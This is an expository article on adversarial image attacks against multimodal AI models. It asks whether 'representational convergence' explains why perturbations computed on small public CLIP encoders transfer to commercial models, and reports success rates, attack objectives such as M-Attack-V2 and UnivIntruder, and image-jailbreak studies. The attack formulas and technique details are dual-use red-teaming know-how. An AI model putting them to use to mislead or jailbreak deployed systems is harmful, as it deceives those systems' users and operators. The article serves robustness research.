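# Representational convergence of vision encoders and the transfer of adversarial attacks from small models to large ones

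## How a surrogate encoder is used, and how two encoders are compared

An adversarial image is a picture with small, deliberate changes to its pixels that cause a neural network to give a wrong answer about it. The changes are usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial images often *transfer*, meaning that changes computed on one network also mislead another, even one with a different architecture. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that transfer lets an attacker target a model without knowing its architecture, parameters or training data.

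Most early work was on image classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list. Researchers have since turned to multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take images along with text and answer in words. The attacker computes the changes to an image on small vision encoders that anyone can download. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, called the image's *embedding*. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used four such encoders to get OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to report content of their choosing on 60% of test images, with access only to the model's public interface (*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*).

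It is not settled why attacks transfer between encoders. One proposed explanation is *representational convergence*, the claim that separately trained models arrange their inputs more similarly as they grow and improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this claim, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, a change that moves a photograph towards "sports car" in a public encoder should do the same in a commercial model. Rival explanations don't require convergence. One is that shared training methods may leave different encoders relying on the same fragile patterns. Another is that attackers have learned to attack several encoders at once and to optimise better.

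### How a multimodal model takes in an image

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a vector, called a *token*. To accept an image, it needs vectors of the same kind. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design typical of current models, in which a vision encoder produces a set of feature vectors from the image and a *projector*, made of one or two learned layers, converts them into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model's layers then process the visual and text tokens together as one sequence.

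The projector can be as simple as a single trainable matrix $W$ that multiplies the encoder's output features $Z$, as in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA. The number of visual tokens depends on how many patches the encoder divides the image into. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches produces 256 tokens.

In this design, everything the language model receives about the picture passes through $Z$. An attacker who can make $Z$ resemble the features of another picture therefore does not need to access or modify the language model.

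*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still start from an encoder pretrained for a separate purpose. But the developers of Kimi K3 trained their encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some other recent models have no separate encoder and feed image patches into the language model directly. Brown and colleagues compared these options in models of up to a few billion parameters, using the same total training compute for each. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about images. So a developer has no strong performance reason to keep a pretrained encoder, and an outsider can't assume that a closed commercial model contains one.

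### How a contrastive encoder learns

The public encoders that attackers use are mostly versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or close relatives of it. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs are in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. SigLIP 2, a widely used later encoder, trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

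Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. The encoders embed all of them, and the training procedure computes the *cosine similarity* of every image with every caption. This is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths: it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training then raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. If $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

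$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. A mirror-image term asks each caption to pick out its image, and the total averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step pushed apart about a billion false pairings. They had first tried to predict the text itself, and found that switching to this matching task made training about four times as efficient as predicting which words a caption contains.

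In vision transformer names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the letter after the hyphen gives the size of the network (B for base, L for large) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels.

This loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so applying the same rotation to every image and caption embedding doesn't change it. Training therefore doesn't fix the axes of the space, and the seventeenth coordinate in one CLIP model has no particular relation to the seventeenth coordinate in another. If two separately trained encoders have something in common, it has to be the arrangement of their embeddings, meaning which images lie close together and which lie far apart.

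### The attack in one formula

Let $x$ be an ordinary image, $x_c$ an image showing the intended content, $\delta$ the change to the pixels, and $f_s$ the *surrogate*, the encoder that the attacker can inspect. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f_s(x+\delta),\, f_s(x_c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The condition on the right is the *perturbation budget*, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Zhao, Li and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. The attacker wants a picture that still looks like $x$ to a person but whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of $x_c$.

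Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute how the cosine would respond to a small change in each pixel. They adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the cosine, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. With an *ensemble* of several surrogates, the attacker looks for a single $\delta$ that maximises the average of their cosines.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in two versions. One perturbed a photograph so that its embedding moved towards the embedding of a caption, computed with CLIP's text encoder. The other moved it towards the embedding of an image generated from the caption. Zhao and colleagues then used the surrogate itself to score how well images matched the caption. With ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, unrelated photographs scored 0.14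 and the generated images scored 0.31. Photographs perturbed towards the generated images scored 0.30, and those perturbed towards the caption scored 0.57.

On the surrogate, images produced by the caption version therefore score as fitting the caption far better than an actual picture of it does. But Zhao, Li and colleagues report that matching images to images works better on other models, and later attacks have mostly adopted this version. A high score on the surrogate thus doesn't guarantee success on other models, perhaps because a score so far above that of any genuine picture comes from exploiting something peculiar to the surrogate.

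The basic objective matches one vector per image, the summary embedding that CLIP compares with captions, but a LLaVA-type multimodal model takes the features of hundreds of patches as input. The attack works on such a model only if a perturbation that shifts the summary embedding also shifts enough of the patch features.

### Kinds of attack

*White-box* attacks use the internals of the model under attack, while *black-box* attacks do not. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the *target*, the model the attacker wants to mislead.

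An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose in advance. (Both kinds have a target model.) For classifiers, the chosen answer is a label. Multimodal models answer in free text, so Zhao, Pang and colleagues instead require the response to match a chosen description in meaning. In one of their examples, the open model BLIP-2 correctly captions an image of an armchair in the shape of an avocado. After a perturbation aimed at a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche, BLIP-2 captions the image as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

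Targeted attacks are much more informative about convergence than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong, and it may be enough to push the image in any of the many directions that might take it out of the region where the model works well. To make the model classify the image as a sports car, a targeted attack has to push the image towards the particular region where that model represents sports cars. If a perturbation computed on a different encoder does this, the two models must have something specific in common, at least for that image.

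Studies also measure success differently. Gu and colleagues describe a fooling rate for classifiers, which is the share of images misleading the surrogate that also mislead the target. Work on multimodal models usually reports an *attack success rate*, which is the share of all perturbed images for which the target's answer matches the intended content, typically as judged by another language model. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.

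All of these attacks change what the model recognises in the picture. An *image jailbreak* instead aims to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The optimisation also differs. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed their images through the entire model, including the language model, to make harmful answers more probable. Across more than 40 open models, these images nearly always worked on the models used to compute them but almost never on others, even those with the same type of vision encoder. The exceptions were close variants of the same model. More recently, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported a jailbreak image that does transfer between models.

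If a jailbreak can fail to transfer between two models with matching encoders, then similar encoders don't make every kind of adversarial image transferable. This is roughly what one would expect if jailbreaks depend on how a particular language model responds to unusual visual tokens, while recognition attacks depend mainly on where the encoder places the image. The convergence explanation is about where encoders place images, so it should be judged on recognition attacks.

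### How to compare two encoders

Two encoders rarely allow a direct comparison of their embeddings. One may output 512 numbers per image and the other 1,024, and the axes are arbitrary anyway. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got around this by comparing relations between images. Take the same $n$ images, and for each encoder $f$ make a table of the inner products between their embeddings:

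$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

This table is the *kernel*. It has $n$ rows and $n$ columns however long the embeddings are, and rotating the whole embedding space doesn't change it. It contains all the distances and angles among the embeddings, so it fully describes the encoder's *embedding geometry* on those images. Two encoders can therefore be compared through their kernels, which are the same size when computed on the same images.

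**Centered kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares the tables as wholes. Write the embeddings from one encoder as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other as the rows of $Y$, and shift each column so that its average is zero. The centred kernels are then $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Now treat each kernel as one very long vector and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is how the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets the score. The inner product of the two long vectors simplifies to $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the result is

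$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling either space leaves it unchanged, but stretching a space more along some directions than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to such stretching. They proved that a score that no invertible linear map can change cannot distinguish between encoders once the embeddings have at least as many independent dimensions as there are images.

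CKA weights each direction in the embedding space by how much the embeddings vary along it, so fine distinctions have little effect on the score. For example, suppose two encoders each have one dimension. Encoder A puts a cat at −3, a dog at −1 and a truck at 4, while encoder B puts both the cat and the dog at −1 and the truck at 2. Then $Y^\top X = 3 + 1 + 8 = 12$, and CKA is $144/(26 \times 6)$, or about 0.92. The score is high even though encoder B can't distinguish the cat from the dog, because the large gap between the animals and the truck dominates the sums.

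The **mutual nearest-neighbour score** looks only at close relations. For each image $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours according to encoder $f$, the set $S_f(i)$, and its $k$ nearest neighbours according to encoder $g$, the set $S_g(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i) \cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose $k$ is 10, and the two encoders share 4 of the 10 nearest neighbours of some image. That image scores 0.4, and the score for the pair of encoders is the average over all the images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the score expected by chance as $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. With 1,024 images, that is about 0.01, or a tenth of a neighbour per image, so a score of 0.4 is about forty times the chance level. With a million images, the chance level falls to 0.00001. A score is therefore hard to interpret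 without the number of images. With only a thousand or so, it tests fairly coarse agreement, because an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near.

Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect this score either. Unlike CKA, it ignores the order of the ten neighbours, the actual distances, and the positions of images outside the ten.

Huh and colleagues chose the mutual nearest-neighbour score for their main results, with $k = 10$ and 1,000 images for comparisons between vision models. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend towards alignment. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also counts how far apart two encoders place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and this may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but how much convergence there seems to be depends partly on accepting it. However, when they applied a range of scores to 78 vision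 models, most of the scores were highly correlated with each other.

It isn't obvious whether a local or a global similarity score suits adversarial images better. A successful perturbation has to place the image among the neighbours of the intended content, which depends on local structure. But it also has to move the image there from a different part of the space, for example from avocado armchairs to sports cars, so the large-scale layout could matter too.

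### The question

The attacker maximises $\cos(f_s(x+\delta), f_s(x_c))$. To mislead the target, the same $\delta$ has to bring the perturbed image close to the intended content in the target's own visual features, which the optimisation doesn't use. Researchers can measure whether a surrogate and another open encoder arrange ordinary photographs similarly, and a high score would make the transfer less surprising. It wouldn't fully explain the transfer, because the attacker has searched for the tiny change that the surrogate is most sensitive to, and two encoders could give every clean image the same neighbours while responding quite differently to that change.

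## What small encoders achieve against current multimodal models

The 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra comes from M-Attack-V2, which Zhao and colleagues ran against six commercial models from four companies in the October 2026 version of their paper. Their main test used 100 pairs of pictures, each with a photograph to perturb and a second picture that shows the intended content. For each pair, they computed a perturbation on four CLIP encoders with a budget of 16, then had the commercial models describe the perturbed photograph.

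They ran two older attacks for comparison, AttackVLM and M-Attack. AttackVLM, the 2023 method of Zhao, Pang and colleagues (a different Zhao), matches whole images on a single encoder. M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, matches random crops on three encoders. M-Attack-V2 refines M-Attack. The table gives results in per cent, and its AttackVLM row covers three versions, each with a different surrogate.

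| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0–2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–5 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 24 | 85 | 88 | 95 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | 53 | 52 | 61 | – | 88 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched | 20 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 35 | 47 |

M-Attack-V2 almost always works on the Claude, Gemini and Grok models, and works more often than not on the three from OpenAI. AttackVLM, the plainest form of the attack, almost never works on any of them. If public and commercial encoders arranged images so similarly that any perturbation carried over, as a simple version of the convergence explanation holds, AttackVLM should do much better. An explanation of why M-Attack-V2 succeeds therefore also has to account for why AttackVLM fails.

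Attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. With the limit halved to 8, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 44% of pairs on Astra, 69% on Gemini and 98% on Grok. At 4, the rates were 13%, 20% and 57%. People can't reliably see even the larger changes. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, participants asked to pick out perturbed images from a mixed set caught 42% of those made with a budget of 16 and 27% of those made with a budget of 8.

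### How much to trust the success rates

A language model decides whether each attack has succeeded. The target first describes both the perturbed photograph and the picture of the intended content. A judge, which is GPT-6.1 Sol in the 2026 tests, then rates how similar the two descriptions are on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counts as a success. (Sol is also one of the targets, but as a judge it only compares texts, so the perturbation can't mislead it directly.)

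A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Li and colleagues' instructions for the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions". When they tested M-Attack on 1,000 images with GPT-4o as the target, the success rate was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. About a quarter of the images therefore counted as successes only because the answer had roughly the right theme.

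For the 2026 models, the last row of the table gives a stricter measure. People wrote a few keywords for each intended picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and the row shows how often the target's description of the perturbed photograph covered all of them. On the three GPT-6 models, this happened for at most a fifth of the pairs. The score probably understates the transfer, since a model's description of the real picture of a child eating cake might not mention the eating. But it still suggests that the attack often transfers the gist of the intended picture and not its details. This is easier to explain than transfer of the details, because two encoders could share a direction towards "children and food" while differing in much else.

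At most 5% of AttackVLM's images passed the same judge at the same threshold of 0.3, so the successes are not an artefact of a lenient judge. An answer about an unrelated picture rarely scores that high by chance.

The results are also subject to sampling error. With 100 pairs, a rate of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points in either direction. The larger test, with 1,000 pairs, is a better guide to the absolute rates. It gave lower rates for M-Attack-V2 on all five models it covered, including a rate 15 points lower on Luna. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, with M-Attack-V2 beating M-Attack by about 25 points on Astra and Sol.

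Repeated runs vary as well. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of budgets, M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 16 scored 68% on Astra and 58% on Luna, compared with 60% and 76% in the main test. Commercial models can answer the same question differently each time, and providers update them without the attacker's knowledge, so these numbers are unlikely to be exactly reproducible. A gap of five or ten points between two targets therefore means little, but the gap between 2% and 60% is far too large for any of this to explain.

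### What counts as small

Three of the four surrogates in M-Attack-V2 are small by current standards. They are two versions of ViT-B/32, trained on different data, and one ViT-B/16. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists 151 million parameters for a CLIP model with ViT-B/32 and 150 million with ViT-B/16. These totals include the text encoder, which an attack that matches images to images doesn't use. *OpenVision* (2025), which describes a family of open vision encoders, gives 86 million parameters for an image encoder of the same "base" size.

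The fourth surrogate, ViT-G/14, is large. The CLIP model that contains it has 2.54 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the others. (M-Attack uses a different encoder, ViT-g/14 with a lowercase "g", whose CLIP model has 1.37 billion.) Some public encoders are much larger. The image encoder in *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024), the largest open CLIP model at its release, has 17.5 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as a base-size encoder.

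The large surrogate probably doesn't account for most of the attack's success. A large encoder alone doesn't make the plain attack effective. In Li and colleagues' tests, AttackVLM with ViT-g/14 succeeded on at most 2% of images on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. M-Attack-V2 can also work without a large encoder, at least on older targets. Zhao and colleagues' ensemble of four base-size encoders succeeded on 99% of pairs on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 90% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 99%, 67% and 97% for the ensemble with ViT-G/14. The large encoder may matter more on the GPT-6 models, which are harder to mislead.

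OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't disclose which vision encoders these models use, or whether the models have separate encoders at all. Each commercial model as a whole is almost certainly far larger than the surrogates, but its encoder may not be. The encoders in *OpenVision*, designed for multimodal models, range from 5 million to 631 million parameters, so ViT-G/14 could well be bigger than the part of the target that processes the image.

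Zhao and colleagues showed that attacks transfer from a few public encoders to large commercial systems. Nobody outside the companies knows how large those systems' encoders are, so the results don't show that attacks transfer from small encoders to large ones. This limits what we can conclude from them about convergence, which is a claim about how representations change as models grow. Testing whether attacks transfer across encoder sizes requires open models.

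### Why results with a single surrogate differ so much

A single small encoder can be enough for a transfer attack, though AttackVLM might suggest otherwise. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack, UnivIntruder, had success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o, using only a ViT-B/32 and the same perturbation budget of 16.

Part of the difference comes from the task. In the M-Attack tests, each of the 100 photographs had its own intended picture, and the target model had to describe something similar to that picture. In the UnivIntruder test, the intended content was always a hen. Xu and colleagues added one fixed pattern to 100 photographs and asked each model to "concisely classify" the resulting images. An answer counted as a success if it named a hen, even if it also named the photograph's real content.

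That last rule makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 named only the hen for 52% of the images, GPT-4 for 34% and GPT-4o for 16%. The other successes were answers that mentioned both things. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural overlay, and Xu and colleagues counted these as failures. They tried only one intended class on the chatbots, and hens may be much easier to impose on a picture than some other concepts. All three chatbots are older than the models in the table above.

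However, the task can't be the whole story, because four rival attacks scored between 1% and 11% on the same three chatbots. UnivIntruder computes its perturbation quite differently from AttackVLM. It looks for a single pattern $T$ that works across a large collection of photographs. For each photograph $x$ with the label $y$, it compares two directions in CLIP's shared space, using the image encoder $E_I$ and the text encoder $E_T$:

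$$\cos\big(E_I(x+T) - E_I(x),\; E_T(\text{hen}) - E_T(y)\big)$$

The first direction is the shift in the image's embedding when the pattern is added. The second is the shift in the text embedding when "hen" replaces the photograph's label. Training raises the cosine between the two directions relative to the same cosine for the other class names, so the pattern has to suggest a hen more strongly than a partridge or a truck. During training, the software also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the perturbed photographs, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions won't score well.

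Using a default budget of 32, Xu and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where they could run many more tests. UnivIntruder made the classifiers label images "hen" 70% of the time on average. Three other attack methods using the same CLIP surrogate averaged 9%, 11% and 28%. Removing the random transformations from UnivIntruder cut its success rate on four types of classifier from 63–85% to 0.4–12%. Removing the competing class names cut it to 14–25%.

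The surrogate and the targets stayed the same in these tests, so the similarity between their embedding geometries was constant, yet the success rate ranged from almost nothing to a large majority. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that two models have little in common, because it may only mean that the attacker searched badly. A high rate is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the perturbations that transfer are typical or a rare kind that a careful search can find.

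### Whole-model jailbreaks, which mostly fail to transfer

Some kinds of image attack do not transfer even when the attacker puts in a lot of effort. The main example is the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested in an unusually thorough study.

The researchers started with 30 open models, each combining one of three types of vision encoder (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP together with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions) with a language model from one of several families. For each model, they optimised an image to elicit answers to a set of harmful questions. Every pixel could take any value, so the attacker had far more freedom than a budget of 16 allows. Claude 3 Opus, another language model, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

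Finding an image that jailbroke the attacked model usually took fewer than 500 steps. Other models were no more vulnerable to the image if they shared the attacked model's encoder, language model or safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked three ensembles of eight models each. The resulting images jailbroke all eight models in the ensemble and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that so many images can jailbreak a given set of models that finding one gives little information about any other model.

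Attacks transferred partially in two situations. In the first, four models were built from the same CLIP encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and trained on overlapping data. An image optimised on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. In the second, attacks transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded quickly with further training. An image optimised when the model had made one pass through its training data gave a score of about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

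A seemingly minor difference in training could block transfer completely. The jailbreaks had no effect on one variant that started from the same components as the attacked model, but whose projector was first trained alone and only then together with the language model. Jailbreaks made with ensembles of eight closely related models scored near the maximum on every other variant but also failed on this one.

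Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight whole models at once and got no transfer, while M-Attack-V2 uses four encoders and misleads GPT-6 Astra more than half the time. Attacking several models at once therefore can't be sufficient for transfer. This isn't a controlled comparison, however, because the two attacks also differ in their objective, their freedom to change pixels and their measure of success.

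## The case that converging representations explain the transfer

The convergence explanation of transfer starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argue that different models' training data all come from the same world, and that a model has to capture the statistical structure of that world to do well on many tasks. Competent models should therefore end up with similar embedding geometries, even if their designs and training data differ. The hypothesis is about ordinary data, so applying it to adversarial images requires a further argument.

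### Competent vision models are more alike

The main evidence for vision is a comparison of 78 networks. Sixty-one are ResNets, an older convolutional design, nearly all trained on fairly small sets of real or computer-generated images. The other 17 are vision transformers of different sizes, trained on tasks ranging from classifying labelled images to matching images with captions, as CLIP does.

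Huh and colleagues first measured how capable each of the 78 networks was by training simple linear classifiers on its embeddings for 19 visual tasks. They counted a task as solved if the accuracy reached 80% of the best result among the networks. They then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using photographs of places from a separate dataset. The more tasks the networks in a group solved, the more alike they were, and weak networks varied much more than strong ones.

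The trend links similarity to competence rather than size, and both are hard to separate here from training data. A network trained only on computer-generated images, for example, is likely to be weak and to have unusual representations. So the comparison isn't good evidence that scaling up encoders makes them converge, a claim that later studies have tested more directly. But similarity among competent encoders may be enough to explain why attacks transfer, since the public CLIP models and the vision systems in commercial products are all competent.

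Similarity also varies by layer. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, networks trained with and without labels have very similar intermediate layers but different final ones. The attack works on the final embedding, so the training objective probably matters. A contrastive surrogate should resemble a contrastive target most.

### Why training might push encoders together

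Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is that every task rules out some ways of arranging the embeddings. An encoder that only has to separate cats from trucks can use almost any arrangement. If it also has to match photographs with millions of different captions, far fewer arrangements work, so two encoders that can do both tasks are more likely to be alike.

Model size may also contribute to convergence. If one representation is best for the training objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and will learn an approximation that depends on its particular design. Larger networks can get closer to the optimum, so their representations should differ less from each other.

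But a large network can also represent many functions that fit its training data equally well, so it might learn a complicated one that no other network shares. The third proposed cause, a bias towards simple solutions, would make this less likely. Deep networks seem to have this bias even when nothing in training explicitly rewards simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that it gets stronger as networks get larger.

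These arguments make convergence plausible, but they don't predict how similar any two encoders should be. The argument about size is also a slightly awkward explanation for the transfer of attacks, because it implies that small encoders have converged the least. Yet on older commercial models, Zhao, Li and colleagues got similar success rates with four base-size surrogates as with an ensemble that included a much larger one. One possible reply is that a base-size CLIP model is already competent enough to have converged as far as transfer requires.

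Huh and colleagues also note that AI researchers tend to favour the same designs, use the same hardware and aim for human-like performance. This could make models similar even if there is no single best way to represent the world.

### What contrastive encoders converge to

Huh and colleagues derive the representation that contrastive learners should converge to. They start with an idealised world of discrete events, each of which can produce observations such as an image or a sentence. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of observation $a$, and $P(a,b)$ the probability that a pair of observations occurring close together is $a$ and $b$.

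In training, the encoder $f$ receives two kinds of pairs. Positive pairs are observations that really did occur together, so the pair $(a,b)$ comes up with probability $P(a,b)$. Negative pairs combine two observations picked independently, so $(a,b)$ comes up with probability $P(a)P(b)$. If a share $\pi$ of all training pairs is positive, the odds that a particular pair $(a,b)$ is a positive one are

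$$\frac{\pi \, P(a,b)}{(1-\pi)\, P(a)P(b)}$$

The encoder's score for the pair is the inner product of the two embeddings. Under the usual loss for telling positives from negatives, the best possible score is the logarithm of these odds. At the optimum, then,

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of $a$ and $b$. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For example, if dogs make up 1% of observations and leads make up 2%, independent picks would produce a dog and a lead 0.02% of the time. If dogs and leads make up 0.5% of co-occurring pairs, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is $\log 25$, or about 3.2. Unrelated things have a PMI of 0. The second term is a constant that shifts all the scores equally. Training a model to pick the true partner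 out of a batch, as CLIP does, leads to the same result apart from a scale factor.

The right-hand side depends only on the statistics of the data, not on the architecture, the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. The left-hand side is an entry in the encoder's kernel. So two contrastive learners that reach the optimum on the same data must have the same kernel, up to a constant and a scale factor.

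Huh and colleagues link the data to reality by assuming that observations correspond one-to-one with events. Images and sentences then have the same co-occurrence probabilities as the events behind them, so an image encoder and a text encoder should also converge on the same kernel. They tried a version of this on colours and found roughly the layout that people perceive, both in counts of which colours appear near each other in photographs and in language models' embeddings of colour words.

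The derivation depends on several assumptions, and some matter more than others for attacks:

- The one-to-one assumption is clearly false, because a photograph doesn't show the back of an armchair and a caption leaves out far more. But it is only needed to compare images with text or with the world. Two image encoders trained on the same pictures can share a kernel without it.
- Both encoders have to reach the optimum, and inner products have to be able to express the PMI table. Huh and colleagues prove that they can if co-occurrence is smooth enough, and they call the condition "somewhat strict". CLIP can only approximate the table, since its cosines are limited to between −1 and 1 and its embeddings have limited dimensions.
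- Both encoders have to learn from the same data. Commercial developers don't train on exactly the datasets behind public CLIP models, so this is the assumption that most needs relaxing.

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) shows that two encoders don't need identical training data to have the same optimum. The paper treats each training set as a selection from one underlying distribution of images and captions. One dataset may favour sharp images and another may favour English captions, but the choice of images must not depend on the captions or vice versa. Under this condition, the paper proves that the best scores for the two datasets differ only by a constant. The condition is restrictive, since a filter that keeps only images with well-matched captions would violate it.

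CLIP needs one more step, because its training compares images with captions and never directly with other images. Suppose two CLIP-like models $f$ and $g$, both with $d$-dimensional embeddings, give every image the same similarity to each of $d$ captions. Put the caption embeddings from the two models into the columns of matrices $T_f$ and $T_g$. Then $T_f^\top f(x) = T_g^\top g(x)$ for every image $x$, and if $T_g$ is invertible,

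$$g(x) = (T_g^\top)^{-1}\, T_f^\top f(x)$$

A single matrix therefore relates the two image encoders. Both models also scale their embeddings to length 1, so if the images are varied enough, the matrix must preserve lengths, which makes it a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

### From matching geometry to matching attacks

A rotation between encoders would explain transfer completely. If $g(x) = R f(x)$ for every image $x$, where $R$ is a rotation, then $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix and

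$$\langle g(a), g(b)\rangle = f(a)^\top R^\top R\, f(b) = \langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$$

The lengths of the vectors don't change either, so every cosine is the same in both encoders. In particular,

$$\cos\big(g(x+\delta), g(x_c)\big) = \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_c)\big)$$

The attacker wants to raise the left side but can't compute it, so they maximise the right side instead. Access to the surrogate would be as good as access to the target's encoder.

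In the table's two-dimensional example, an attacker uses a surrogate $f$ to perturb a photograph of an armchair towards a sports car. The two possible targets are $g$ and $h$.

| | Surrogate $f$ | Target $g$ | Target $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Sports car | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Perturbed armchair | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| Cosine of perturbed armchair with sports car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
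| Cosine of perturbed armchair with armchair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Target $g$ is the surrogate rotated by 90 degrees, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The attack works equally well on both models because, in each, the perturbed armchair is closer to the sports car than to the armchair. This holds even though the models' coordinates look unrelated and their embeddings of the sports car are at right angles.

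Target $h$ gives both photographs exactly the same embeddings as $g$. Suppose it does the same for every other photograph. CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score between $h$ and the surrogate would then both be perfect. Yet the perturbation hardly moves the armchair's embedding in $h$, so the attack fails.

This is the weak step in the argument, because the cosines have to be equal for the perturbed image $x + \delta$, whereas studies of convergence compare encoders on natural images.

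### How encoders could differ just beside a photograph

A function's values at a set of points don't determine its slopes there, and the attacker relies on slopes. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and a perturbation with a budget of 16 can change each of them by 16 levels. For the cosine to rise from 0 to 0.8, as in the table, each one-level change to a number has to add only about 0.0000003 on average. The attack chooses the direction of each change so that a huge number of these tiny effects add up.

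Now suppose that the target is just as sensitive to each number, but the signs are unrelated to the surrogate's. The effects then mostly cancel, and the target's cosine typically changes by only about 0.002. If the signs match for 60% of the numbers, the cosine rises by 0.16. These figures are only a rough guide, because they treat the encoders as linear and all the effects as equal in size. Transfer depends on whether these tiny slopes agree, and comparing how two encoders arrange whole photographs would hardly detect that agreement.

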